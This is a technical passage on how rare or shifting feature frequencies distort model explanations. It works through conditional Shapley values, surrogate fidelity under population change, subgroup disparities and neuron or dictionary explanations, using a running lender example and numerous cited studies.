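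Attribution methods can introduce biases of their own. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn, and the models did no better than chance. Yet six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, favoured particular tokens or positions more consistently than random scores would. For example, Integrated Gradients favoured full stops over commas in one model. Some of these biases may come from the models, which still compute an output from their input even when trained on random labels. Kamp and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to the methods because different methods gave different results for the same model. They used common words and punctuation marks, so the experiment does not test whether any method favours rare tokens.

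The best evidence of an explanation that exaggerates the effect of frequency comes from research on the internal connections of language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five models for circuits, which are small sets of connections that are enough to perform a task. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They ran the search separately for tokens from four frequency bands and for a mixed sample.

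The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences probably came from the search rather than from the models processing rare tokens in their own way. Repeated searches within one band also returned different circuits, and connections found in only one band also helped with tokens from the others. A core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Input scores might be misleading in a similar way, but researchers would have to test that separately.

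Some scores are designed to overrate rare words. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) looks for words that trigger needlessly defensive answers, and divides each word's Integrated Gradients score by its frequency in English. If two words affect the model equally but one is 100 times rarer, its score is 100 times higher. This helps to find unusual words that developers may want to examine, but it is not a faithful account of the model, because the model does not use the frequency weight. A model that uses TF-IDF does apply such a weight, so an explanation of that model has to include it. *Double Trouble* (2021) describes the opposite error in a method that fills in removed words with a language model. The method gives predictable words scores near zero, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

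### Weights learned from a few examples

A score can be faithful to the model even when the model's weight is a poor estimate of the true effect. The standard-error formula used above for LIME's samples also applies to the lender's training data, if σ stands for the scatter of real outcomes around the model's predictions. Suppose the lender fitted a linear model to 10,000 past loans and this scatter is 5 points. The standard error would then be 0.1 for the high-balance weight and 1.6 for the tax-lien weight. The fitted weight of 4 for the lien would be compatible with a true effect between about 1 and 7.

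The problem grows with the number of rare features. If the lender recorded 1,000 features as rare as the lien and none of them affected repayment, the largest fitted weight would still be about 5 points by chance. The explanation for an applicant with that feature would rank it first, above the 2 points for a high balance. The attribution would be correct, since the model did add those points, but the weight would come from noise in the training data rather than any effect on repayment.

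Developers usually limit such errors by penalising large coefficients during training, which has the most effect where there is little data. TF-IDF weakens this protection for rare words. In the corpus of 1,000 documents, the word found in one document needs a coefficient of 0.14 to change the score by 1 point, while the word found in 500 needs 0.59. A penalty on squared coefficients is therefore 18 times smaller for the rare word. The explanation correctly ranks that word highly, but the word's weight is more likely to be due to chance.

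Rerunning the explanation cannot reveal this problem, because every run describes the same model. An auditor could retrain the model on different samples of the data and see how much the lien's weight changes. A simpler check is to print each feature's score with the number of training rows that have that feature. A reader who sees "tax lien, 4 points, 10 cases" has reason to doubt the model, even though the attribution is unchanged.

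Language models also learn less reliably from rare words. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) recorded each token's gradients during training, which indicate how strongly the training examples push the model to change. Rarer tokens had larger gradients, which suggests that the model had not yet learned a stable way to use them.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, where a model passes if it prefers the correct sentence. Models were less accurate when the sentences used very rare words than when the same constructions used common words. Because rare words usually split into more tokens, the researchers also matched sentences by token count, and the drop in accuracy remained in every model.

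Rare words made some constructions harder, but all seven base models did better with very rare words than with common ones when a distracting noun came between the subject and the verb. In "the keys that the man lost are here", for example, a model may wrongly match the verb to "man". The researchers suggest that common words bring familiar associations that can mislead a model. Low frequency is therefore a reason to check what a model has learned about a feature, but not proof that the model has learned it badly.

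## Does conditioning on the data stop rare values from receiving undue credit?

Conditional Shapley values compare an applicant with people in the records who share some of the applicant's values. The lender's 10,000 records contain about ten tax liens, and matching on two or three more features may leave nobody except the applicant. An average over so few people is a poor estimate, and its errors tend to give the rare value credit that belongs to other features. Conditioning can therefore cause the overrating that some people hope it will prevent.

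### Matching rows in the records

Sundararajan and Najmi compute conditional values from a dataset much as cohort Shapley does, but they require exact matches. They go through the features in a random order. For each feature, they delete the rows that differ from the applicant on it and credit the feature with the resulting change in the average output. A feature's final score is its average credit over all the orders.

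The procedure fails if every value in the applicant's row is unique, which can easily happen with exact incomes or blood-test results. Conditioning on the first feature in the order then removes every other row, so the average becomes the model's output for the applicant. That feature gets the whole difference, leaving nothing for the later ones. Since every feature comes first equally often, they all get the same score, whatever the model does with them.

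Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the model f = y², which ignores its other input, x. Almost all rows in the data are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average output is 2.5. The input to explain is (5, 5), which has a tiny probability and an output of 25. Matching on x = 5 leaves only that row, and so does matching on y = 5. Each feature therefore gets half of the 22.5-point difference, which violates the Dummy axiom because x should get no credit.

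The scores change if the data also contain (5, 1) rows that are as rare as the (5, 5) rows. The model outputs 1 for these rows, so the average output for rows with x = 5 is now 13. When x comes first it gets 13 − 2.5 = 10.5, and when it comes second it gets 0, so its average is 5.25.

| Method and data | x (unused) | y |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, with or without the extra rows | 0 | 22.5 |
| Row matching, only (5, 5) has x = 5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
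| Row matching, equally rare rows (5, 1) added | 5.25 | 17.25 |

If k rows had x = 5 and all of them except (5, 5) had the usual average output of 2.5, x would score 11.25/k, or about 1.1 with ten rows, even though the model and the input are unchanged. The rarest values therefore receive the most undue credit.

The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a lasso regression to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Row matching still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, which made every value unique, all ten features got the same score.

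One unique value is enough to distort an explanation, even if thousands of people share the applicant's other values. Suppose a model adds up separate terms for independent features, and the applicant also has a unique value for a feature the model doesn't use. Once the calculation conditions on that value, only the applicant's row remains, so the unused feature gets the credit for every feature not yet added. Each of the other features is added later in half of all orders, so the unused feature gets half of the total difference, however many other features there are. If ten features should have received 10% each, they get 5% each and the unused one gets 50%.

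A rare feature that the model does use can also receive too much credit. If only one person in the lender's records had a lien, and that person also had a high balance, the lien would score about 4.5 and the balance 0.5, instead of 4 and 1. The scores are almost the same when everyone with a lien has a high balance, because with a single lien it's impossible to tell from the records whether the two always occur together or did so once by chance.

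### Smoothing and modelled distributions

Sundararajan and Najmi tried accepting near matches, counting two patients as alike on a feature if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. This reduced the sensitivity to noise, but the two thresholds gave different scores, and they found no clear way to choose between them.

Smoothing helps less with a yes-or-no feature. A lien that occurs in one row in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so having a lien and not having one are more than 30 standard deviations apart, and either setting would still require an exact match. A tolerance wide enough to treat the two as alike would remove the undue credit, but it would also give the lien a score of zero in a model that adds 4 points for it.

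Another remedy is to train a surrogate model that predicts the output from any subset of the features, as Frye and colleagues did with a neural network. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that the network with the lowest training error would return exactly the averages that row matching gives. A flexible network can therefore reproduce the problem by fitting its training data too closely. Strong regularisation, which discourages a close fit, may prevent this, but it is another form of smoothing, and someone has to decide how much to use.

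Yeh and colleagues tested several estimators on the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignores a third feature. All three features followed independent standard normal distributions. The input to explain was (3, −3, 10), for which the correct conditional scores are 30, 30 and 0. When they estimated the distribution by smoothing the data and sampling from the result, the unused feature still scored higher than the average of the other two with about 1,000 rows, but its score fell to nearly zero with more than 10,000. With a supervised surrogate, the unused feature scored higher than the average of the other two even with 100,000 rows.

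That is a harsh test, because a value ten standard deviations from the mean would almost never recur in 100,000 rows, while a one-in-a-thousand lien would recur about 100 times. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, ran a test much closer to the lender's case. They added a column of random noise to bicycle-rental data and to census data. The noise was centred on 0 in 99.9% of rows and on 10 in the rest. It was independent of everything else, so its correct score was always zero.

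The surrogate was trained on the whole training set, which had 15,379 rows for the bicycle data and 32,561 for the census data, so the rare values would have appeared in about 15 and 33 rows, respectively. The surrogate-based scores still gave the noise column high importance in predictions where it had a rare value. This is the most direct evidence that scores based on estimated conditional values can give rare values too much credit, although it covers only one kind of estimator.

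### Two sources of error

Zhao and colleagues divide the error in a conditional score into two parts:

error = (estimate − its limit with unlimited data) + (that limit − true value).

Observation bias is the part of the error that comes from having too few rows, and structural bias is the part that comes from wrong assumptions. Row matching has no structural bias, because it would give the right answer with unlimited data, but it can have a large observation bias. A fixed reference profile uses no rows, so it has no observation bias, but if the goal is a conditional score, its structural bias can be large and more data won't reduce it.

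Assumptions that reduce one error tend to increase the other. For example, the marginal calculation assumes that features are independent. In the experiments, its observation bias levelled off at about 1,000 rows, while the surrogate's was still much higher at 10,000 rows of census data. But a classifier trained to spot artificial rows flagged 54% of the marginal calculation's mixed rows in the bicycle data and 45% in the census data.

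This framework treats the true conditional value as the correct answer. Someone who wants to explain only the model would say the marginal score has no structural bias.

### Weighting or discarding unusual rows

Yeh and colleagues tried to avoid the conditional distribution altogether. A conditional average divides by the probability of the values it conditions on, which allows one row in 10,000 to determine the result. Their joint-baseline method leaves out that division. It fills in absent features from a fixed baseline x′, as Baseline Shapley does, and multiplies the model's output by the probability density p of the resulting row:

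v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) · p(x_S, x′_rest).

They prove that this is the only payoff that satisfies a set of axioms about both the model and the data. One axiom limits how much changes to the model in low-density regions can affect the payoff. To test this, they trained a network on census data with a deliberate bias related to sex, then altered its behaviour on unusual inputs, which left its predictions unchanged for over 99% of test cases. The conditional scores for sex fell by more than half, while the joint-baseline score fell only slightly. Conditional values are therefore still vulnerable to the manipulation that Frye and colleagues had hoped they would prevent.

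The method's main drawback is that its scores describe f · p instead of the model f. Taufiq and colleagues point this out with an example in which x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying by the density p cancels x₁ and leaves a function of x₂ alone. The version of the method that averages over many baselines therefore gives x₁ a score of zero, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

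Yeh and colleagues' own image tests fit this objection. They deleted each method's highest-scoring pixels from 50 photographs. Deleting the pixels chosen by joint-baseline scores lowered f · p the most, but deleting those chosen by ordinary Baseline Shapley lowered the model's output more.

ManifoldShap, the method from Taufiq and colleagues that sets features by intervention but keeps only mixed rows inside a chosen region, still explains f. Its payoff is the average output over the mixed rows that remain:

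v(S) = E[f(X) · 1(X in region) | do(X_S = x_S)] / P(X in region | do(X_S = x_S)),

where 1(X in region) equals 1 for rows inside the region and 0 for rows outside it. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic rows can decide which ones to keep.

In Taufiq and colleagues' experiment with two correlated features, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first at 4% of points, compared with about 20% for the joint-baseline method and more than 30% for conditional values. The researchers also used two crime datasets to build classifiers that relied only on race for realistic rows and only on two irrelevant columns, both correlated with race, for unrealistic rows. Marginal, conditional and joint-baseline scores ranked one of these columns first more often than race. ManifoldShap never ranked either column first, and it ranked race first for most people.

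These main experiments do not examine people with rare values separately, but Taufiq and colleagues warn that the scores become less accurate as causal explanations when the region is sparse. They also prove that an unused feature scores zero if it does not affect whether a row falls inside the region. A region learned from scarce data may not meet this condition. For example, if the only person with a lien has a high balance, the classifier may reject every mixed row with a lien and a low balance.

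The table shows each method's result for that case. The records cover 10,000 people, half of whom have a high balance worth 2 points, and the two features are in fact independent. The joint-baseline calculation uses a baseline with neither feature and takes probabilities from the records.

| Method | Lien's score if the model ignores liens | Lien's score if a lien adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conditional value | 0 | 4 |
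| Marginal | 0 | 4 |
| Row matching | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Smoothing that treats lien and no lien as alike | 0 | 0 |
| Joint baseline | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| ManifoldShap, region limited to observed combinations | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The joint-baseline score is negative because adding the lien turns a common profile into a very rare one, which reduces f · p even when it raises the risk score. The method stops the lien from getting undue credit, but its explanation would present the main reason for an applicant's refusal as having counted in their favour. Yeh and colleagues' outlier test could not reveal this fault because it treated any score of zero or less for the unused feature as ideal.

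### Newer estimators

Recent work has made conditional values faster to estimate. The most accurate approach is often to train a separate regression model for each of the 2^M subsets of M features, which may take days. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) replaces these models with TabPFN, a network that its developers had already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes the lender's rows as context and predicts without further training.

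The error measure was the squared difference between the model's output for a case and the estimated average output for cases that share some of its values, averaged over all subsets of shared values and all test cases. On data about abalone, a shellfish, TabPFN's error was 1.142, compared with 1.180 for the best earlier method and 9.144 for assuming that features are independent. TabPFN took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although on different hardware. For models whose output jumps abruptly, such as tree ensembles, it was slightly less accurate than tree-based estimators.

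TabPFN's training on other tables might help with rare values, since it doesn't have to learn everything from ten liens. But Olsen and Christensen report only errors averaged over whole test sets. A value found in one row in a thousand would contribute about a thousandth of such an average, so an estimator could do well on this measure and still give every tax lien the wrong score. Their census test set had 162 people, so it would have an 85% chance of containing nobody with a value that rare.

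Confidence intervals could at least show readers when data are scarce. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides them for a global measure of how much knowing a feature improves predictions of the model's output, averaged over everyone. In a simulation with 500 rows and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of repetitions.

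These intervals would not help an applicant with a lien, because they describe an average over a population in which almost nobody has one. The theory also assumes continuous features whose density never falls below some minimum, which excludes yes-or-no features and regions with little data. In practice, a sample of 500 rows has a 61% chance of containing no liens. An interval for a single person's score would be more useful, but according to the same paper, it would have to rely on data from similar people and would contain the true value too rarely in small samples.

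### Associations that conditioning creates

Some undue credit would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose the lender flags an application for review if the applicant has a lien or has missed a payment. Liens occur in 0.1% of applications and missed payments in 10%, independently of each other. The model adds 4 points for a lien and ignores the other two features, the missed payment and the flag.

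Any flagged applicant who has not missed a payment must have a lien. Once the calculation has matched on the flag, also matching on the clean payment record therefore raises the average output from about 0.04 to 4. For an applicant with a lien, a flag and no missed payments, the exact conditional scores are 2.66 for the lien, 0.68 for the flag and 0.66 for the clean payment record. The clean record appears to raise the risk, although it is unrelated to liens in the population as a whole and has no effect on the model's output.

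Statisticians call this collider bias, in which two independent causes become associated once someone conditions on their common effect. A 2026 method called cc-Shapley corrects it by using knowledge of which features cause which. The lender would need that knowledge, which is easy to get for a flag it sets itself but harder for liens and card balances. Data sparsity is a separate problem, which the correction does not fix because it adds no liens to the records.

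### When an unused feature deserves credit

Zhao and colleagues defend giving credit to features the model does not use. They added a column for minutes worked per week to census data that already recorded hours. The model used only the hours, and marginal scores gave the minutes no credit. But the two columns contain the same information, so anyone who wants to know what information predicts the output should score them equally. The surrogate-based scores came closer, giving both columns some credit, but not equal amounts.

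*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* takes a similar view, treating marginal and conditional values as answers to different questions. On this view, the 0.66 for a clean payment record is also correct, because the record helps identify a lien once the flag is known. The record would still be a poor reason to give an applicant, who might conclude that missing a payment would have helped.

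The defence applies only to associations that would hold for new applicants. Hours and minutes, for example, will always match. In the y² example, if the table covers the whole population, x = 5 identifies the output of 25, and 11.25 is a fair score for the information it provides. If the table is a sample, that association is based on only one row, and the (5, 1) rows show how easily more data could weaken it. Zhao and colleagues' noise column carried no information, so its high scores were errors under either interpretation.

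An auditor can check for such errors by adding a control column, much as Zhao and colleagues did. The column would mark the applicant and nine randomly chosen people, making it as rare as the tax lien. In the lender's model, row matching would give this meaningless column about 0.45 points on average for the applicant with a lien and a high balance. The high balance, which adds 2 points and should score 1, would get about 0.7. If a real feature shared by only ten people had a conditional score of 0.45, the auditor would have no reason to believe that the lender learned anything from it.

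## Do explanations hold when feature frequencies change?

Suppose the lender begins taking applications from a region where 20% of people have a tax lien, compared with 0.1% before. If it keeps its model, every applicant's risk score stays the same and only the mix of applicants changes. If it retrains the model on the new applications, the risk scores may change too. Old explanations can fail in either case, but for different reasons.

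If the model stays fixed, the explanation for someone the lender has already refused is still correct, because the lien still added 4 points. Updating the reference sample would lower the lien's marginal score from 3.996 to 3.2, but only because the person would then be compared with a population in which liens are common. The explanation is less certain to hold for other people.

### Consistency and sufficiency

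Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure this in two ways. Let f be a classifier, e(x) the explanation of its prediction for input x, and x′ another input drawn from the population in which people use the classifier. Then

consistency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) ),

sufficiency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′ ).

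Consistency covers only inputs that receive the same explanation, while sufficiency covers every input that the explanation fits, including those that receive a different one. Averaging either measure over the population gives a single figure for the explanation method.

Their example is a classifier that identifies the type of landscape in a photo and explains the answer "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Suppose it gives a different answer only for photos of zebras in zoos, which make up 2% of the zebra photos. The explanation's sufficiency is then 0.98. If zoo photos made up 40% of the zebra photos, sufficiency would be 0.60 for the same classifier and explanation. Consistency could be 1 in both collections if the method explains the zoo photos differently, for example with "contains a fence".

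If zebra photos went from 1% to 30% of the collection and 2% of them still came from zoos, the explanation's sufficiency would still be 0.98. Sufficiency depends on what else the inputs with the explanation's features contain, so it does not change when those features become more or less common, as long as those inputs stay the same in other respects.

The same is true of the lender's model, which refuses anyone who scores at least 3. "Has a tax lien" is a sufficient reason for refusal in any population, because a lien adds 4 points, which is always enough. "Has a low card balance" is a good explanation for an acceptance while liens are rare, but its sufficiency falls from 0.999 to 0.80 once 20% of applicants have liens. When a rare feature becomes common, the explanations that leave it out can therefore lose the most sufficiency. Dasgupta and co-authors make a similar point about an animal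 recogniser, whose explanations could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

For Anchors, sufficiency is precision measured on real inputs instead of the altered ones that the algorithm generates. Dasgupta and colleagues measured it for a 38-year-old in census data whom a model had predicted to earn no more than $50,000. With a required precision of 0.5, Anchors returned a rule that fitted 7,438 people in the test set, of whom 7,049 had the same prediction. Raising the required precision to 0.95 produced a narrower rule that fitted 1,690 people, of whom 1,655 had the same prediction.

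| Rule | Sufficiency in the test set | Sufficiency if exceptions were five times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The last column counts each exception five times. The two rules look almost equally good in the original data, but the broad one could worsen much more if the population changes.

LIME and SHAP are harder to test because it is unclear from their scores which other people an explanation applies to. Dasgupta and co-authors therefore study only their consistency. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its scores always add up to the model's output minus a fixed average, so two people with identical scores must have the same output. LIME has no such guarantee. But perfect consistency is only weak evidence in SHAP's favor, because an explanation that merely repeated the decision would also have it.

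### How the best method can depend on the population

To show that the population matters, the same researchers split the census test data into two populations. They put each person who earned at most $50,000 in the first population with probability 0.75, and each person who earned more with probability 0.25. The rest went into the second. They then estimated the consistency of four explanation methods in each population, using the same model. Anchors was the most consistent in the first population, at 0.934, and SHAP in the second, at 0.885.

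The split changed feature frequencies only as a side effect of changing the mix of incomes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a feature becoming more common. It also made high scores easier to get in the first population than in the second. About a quarter of people in the census data earn more than $50,000, so the first population was about 90% low earners and the second about 50%. If the model's predictions had the same proportions, two people picked at random would receive the same prediction 82% of the time in the first population and 50% in the second. Anchors' 0.934 would then be a smaller improvement over a useless explanation than SHAP's 0.885.

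SHAP's estimated consistency was below 1, despite the proof, because of how the researchers had to estimate it. The estimate compares people who share an explanation, but exact SHAP scores almost never repeat. On the census data, the estimated consistency was 0.02 with exact scores and 0.95 after rounding them to one decimal place. Rounding makes the comparison possible but also groups people whose scores differ slightly.

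Rare features make these estimates harder still. If an explanation applies to a share q of the population, the chance that none of the other n − 1 people in a test set fits it is about

exp(−(n − 1)q).

If tax liens have a frequency of 0.001, the chance that a sample includes nobody with one is 37% for 1,000 people and 0.7% for 5,000. When no other case matches an explanation, the estimator gives that explanation a score of zero, however good it is. In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as both model and explanation, so its true consistency and sufficiency were 1. The estimate reached 0.9 only with 4,300 test rows.

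### Surrogates in a new population

A surrogate model can match the original perfectly in one population while relying on the wrong features. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, describe a case where two features always agree, the model uses only one of them and the surrogate uses only the other. The surrogate's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the model, is 1. If the features became independent and each was positive half the time, its fidelity would fall to 0.5.

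"Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations" (2020) introduced a method called ROPE and compared it with LIME, SHAP and MUSE, which summarises a model with a set of rules. The study used records of defendants in two states, students in two school districts and patients in two Californian counties. It trained a neural network and built the explanations on one group, then measured their fidelity on the other. To cover a whole dataset with LIME or SHAP, it kept the local models for a few representative people and applied the nearest one to each new person.

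| Method | Defendants | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |

The drops for LIME and SHAP show the risk of reusing an old explanation for new people, but not that a fresh LIME or SHAP explanation would be less faithful in the new population. The drop alone is also not enough to judge a method. The single logistic regression in the last row lost no fidelity on the students, but it only matched LIME's fidelity after LIME's had fallen.

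ROPE gets its robustness by training the surrogate E to match the model B on altered inputs as well as real ones. It minimises

E_x [ max over δ of loss( E(x + δ), B(x + δ) ) ],

where δ is a limited change to a few features. For each person, the training therefore looks for the small change that makes the surrogate fit worst. In the lender's case, one such change would be to add a lien to an applicant who has none, so the surrogate would have to handle liens correctly even if almost nobody in the data had one.

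MUSE, which uses only the training data, had the largest relative drop on all three datasets. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP held up somewhat better because they alter their inputs. These altered inputs may be off-distribution, which supporters of data-based explanations want to avoid, but an input that is rare in one population may be common in another. The methods also differ in other ways, so the result is only weak support for querying the model on unusual inputs.

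The researchers also ran simulations that changed one aspect of the population at a time. When they changed the correlations between features, LIME and SHAP lost almost as much fidelity as MUSE. When they changed only the features' averages, the losses for LIME and SHAP were closer to ROPE's. For a yes-or-no feature, the average is its frequency, so a change in frequency alone may be less harmful than a change in which features occur together. The simulated features were continuous, though, and none had rare values.

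In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices using only data from the middle 80% of the income distribution, then trained a linear surrogate to imitate the network. Eshbaugh measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and compared the two models' errors in predicting real prices.

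| Incomes | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At low incomes, the surrogate's fidelity fell by more than half, while the network was almost as accurate as before. At high incomes, fidelity hardly changed, but the network's error rose so much that the surrogate predicted more accurately than the network. Checking only fidelity or only accuracy would therefore not have detected both the surrogate's failure at low incomes and the network's failure at high incomes.

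Eshbaugh attributes the fall in R² at low incomes to the network's highly nonlinear behavior. The fall may also reflect the choice of measure. R² compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of the network's outputs, so it can fall simply because the outputs for a group are more alike. Also reporting the average gap between the surrogate's and the network's outputs would distinguish these explanations.

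### Differences between subgroups

A new region is one way to get a different population, but an existing dataset already contains many. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, look for subgroups in which a feature's average score differs greatly from its average in the whole dataset:

disparity = | average score in the subgroup − average score overall |.

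Each subgroup is defined by a weighted combination of protected attributes, such as race, sex and age. There are too many combinations to check one by one, so an algorithm searches for the subgroup with the largest disparity within a given size range. The disparities were measured on people whose data the search had not used. In about half the cases, the search found a subgroup with a larger disparity than any subgroup based on a single attribute.

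For a random forest that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS records, the number of prior offences mattered much more in a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men. This subgroup was about 9% of the training data, and the model's accuracy on it was about 1% lower than overall. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7%, cut the false positive rate by 7.5% and more than halved the disparity. In this case, developers could use the difference in importance scores to find something to improve.

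Their most striking number is less informative. In US census data, LIME rated age 225 times as important in one subgroup as in the whole population. Age averaged a score of about −0.11 in the subgroup and almost exactly zero overall, and dividing by a number that small can make any ratio look enormous. An average close to zero also does not mean that the model ignores age, because positive scores for some people can cancel negative scores for others.

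In a linear model, a disparity can arise from feature frequencies alone. If the reference sample is the whole dataset, a feature's marginal scores, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), average zero overall. In a subgroup g, where the feature's average is μᵢ,g instead of μᵢ, the average score is

βᵢ(μᵢ,g − μᵢ).

Suppose 5% of people in one town have a tax lien, compared with 0.1% overall. The lien's average score is 4 × (0.05 − 0.001) = 0.196 in the town and zero overall, although the model adds 4 points for a lien wherever the applicant lives. Among people who have a lien, the score is 3.996 both in the town and overall. A subgroup report should therefore give the feature's frequency and its average score among people who have it, since a single average mixes the two. Chang and colleagues also warn that a disparity does not prove a model is unfair, and present their method as a guide to where analysts should look.

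Their search covered subgroups of 1% to 25% of the data. It could find a town where liens are common, but it would not have looked for the one applicant in a thousand who has a lien.

### Explanations built for a cohort

Another drawback of averaging ordinary scores over a subgroup is that SHAP usually compares each member with people outside it, so the model's behaviour elsewhere can affect the result. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead recalculates every score using only the rows in the person's own cohort. It forms the first cohorts by assigning each row to the nearest of a set of randomly chosen centres. After calculating the scores, it moves the cohorts' boundaries so that people in the same cohort have similar explanations, then recalculates the scores. It repeats this until the fit stops improving.

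One test of CohEx measured how much a model's outputs outside a cohort affected the cohort's explanations. It kept the outputs inside the cohort unchanged and replaced some of those outside it with random ones. For a model of bicycle rentals, the explanations changed by a squared distance of 0.50 with CohEx and 3.19 with an otherwise similar method that calculated the scores only once.

This makes a cohort's explanation less sensitive to changes in the rest of the population, but the cohorts themselves are unstable. On the bicycle data, CohEx's cohorts from different runs had only 44% agreement, where 100% means identical cohorts, while a method based on a decision tree produced the same cohorts every time. An applicant could therefore be put in a different cohort and get a different explanation because the lender ran the software again.

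Cohorts can also hide the most important feature. In a cohort where everyone has a tax lien, the lien would score zero, as it did in the comparison with refused applicants. The lender would need to tell these people separately that the lien was the main reason for refusal.

### A network's internal units

Researchers also explain the units inside a neural network, often by finding the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and describing what they have in common. These descriptions can depend on the dataset just as much as explanations of a single input's features do.

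Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this with a neuron in the last layer of the language model BERT. They kept the network the same and changed only the text they ran through it. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, its strongest responses showed a third pattern, such as characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

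Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 BERT neurons and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of text. At least one pattern was clear to both human annotators in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But the figure was 82% for sets chosen by a random combination of neurons, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a particular neuron represents it. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's internal space, and partly to similar sentences being close together in that space, so that the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another.

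Looking only at the strongest activations makes such mistakes easier. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this kind of test measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that match the description. For example, if a neuron responds only to the three pictures of pet dogs and cats in a set of six animal pictures, the description "pets" has a recall of 1, but so does "animals", which is too broad. Checking the pictures that do not activate the neuron would rule out "animals".

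This explains only part of the BERT result. Checking weakly activating Quora questions could show that the neuron does not respond to many questions about songs, but it would still take text from Wikipedia to show that the neuron also responds to historical events. A good test therefore needs a wider range of both activations and data.

How often a unit is active also affects the choice of measure. Suppose a neuron responds to exactly 0.1% of inputs, and a faulty description covers those inputs and an equal number of others. The description's accuracy is still 0.999, because the neuron is inactive and the description doesn't apply for almost all inputs. Its intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs that fit both by the number that fit either, is only 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by adding or removing labels at random. Only five, including correlation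 and intersection over union, reliably gave worse scores in both cases. Most failures occurred because the measure didn't work well when activations were rare.

For a newer family of explanations, a mathematical result links the damage to the size of the shift. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, summarise the activity h in a body of text by its second-moment matrix,

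M = E[h hᵀ].

The r leading eigenvectors of M are the directions that carry most of the activity. Let Π_old and Π_new be the projections onto these directions for the original text and the new text. The distance between them satisfies

‖Π_new − Π_old‖ ≤ (2/γ) · ‖M_new − M_old‖,

where γ is the gap between the rth and the next eigenvalue of M_old. They call the distance between Π_new and the dictionary's own main directions the faithfulness gap. If the dictionary fits the original text well, a small shift in second moments guarantees a small gap. A large shift permits a large gap but does not make one inevitable.

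Feature frequency affects explanations through M. A direction that appears with strength a in a fraction p of inputs contributes about p·a² to M. If a feature goes from appearing in 0.1% of inputs to 20%, its contribution grows 200-fold, and a direction that the dictionary could previously omit may become one of the main directions.

Lim and co-authors' correction rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 unlabelled samples of activity from the new text. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B with recent web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to provoke false answers. They mainly measured how far the model's output falls after removing the 32 features that the explanation ranks highest. For GPT-2 with a transcoder on the false-answer prompts, the score rose from 0.74 with the old dictionary to 0.96 with the corrected one. For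 Pythia, it rose from 1.02 to 1.69.

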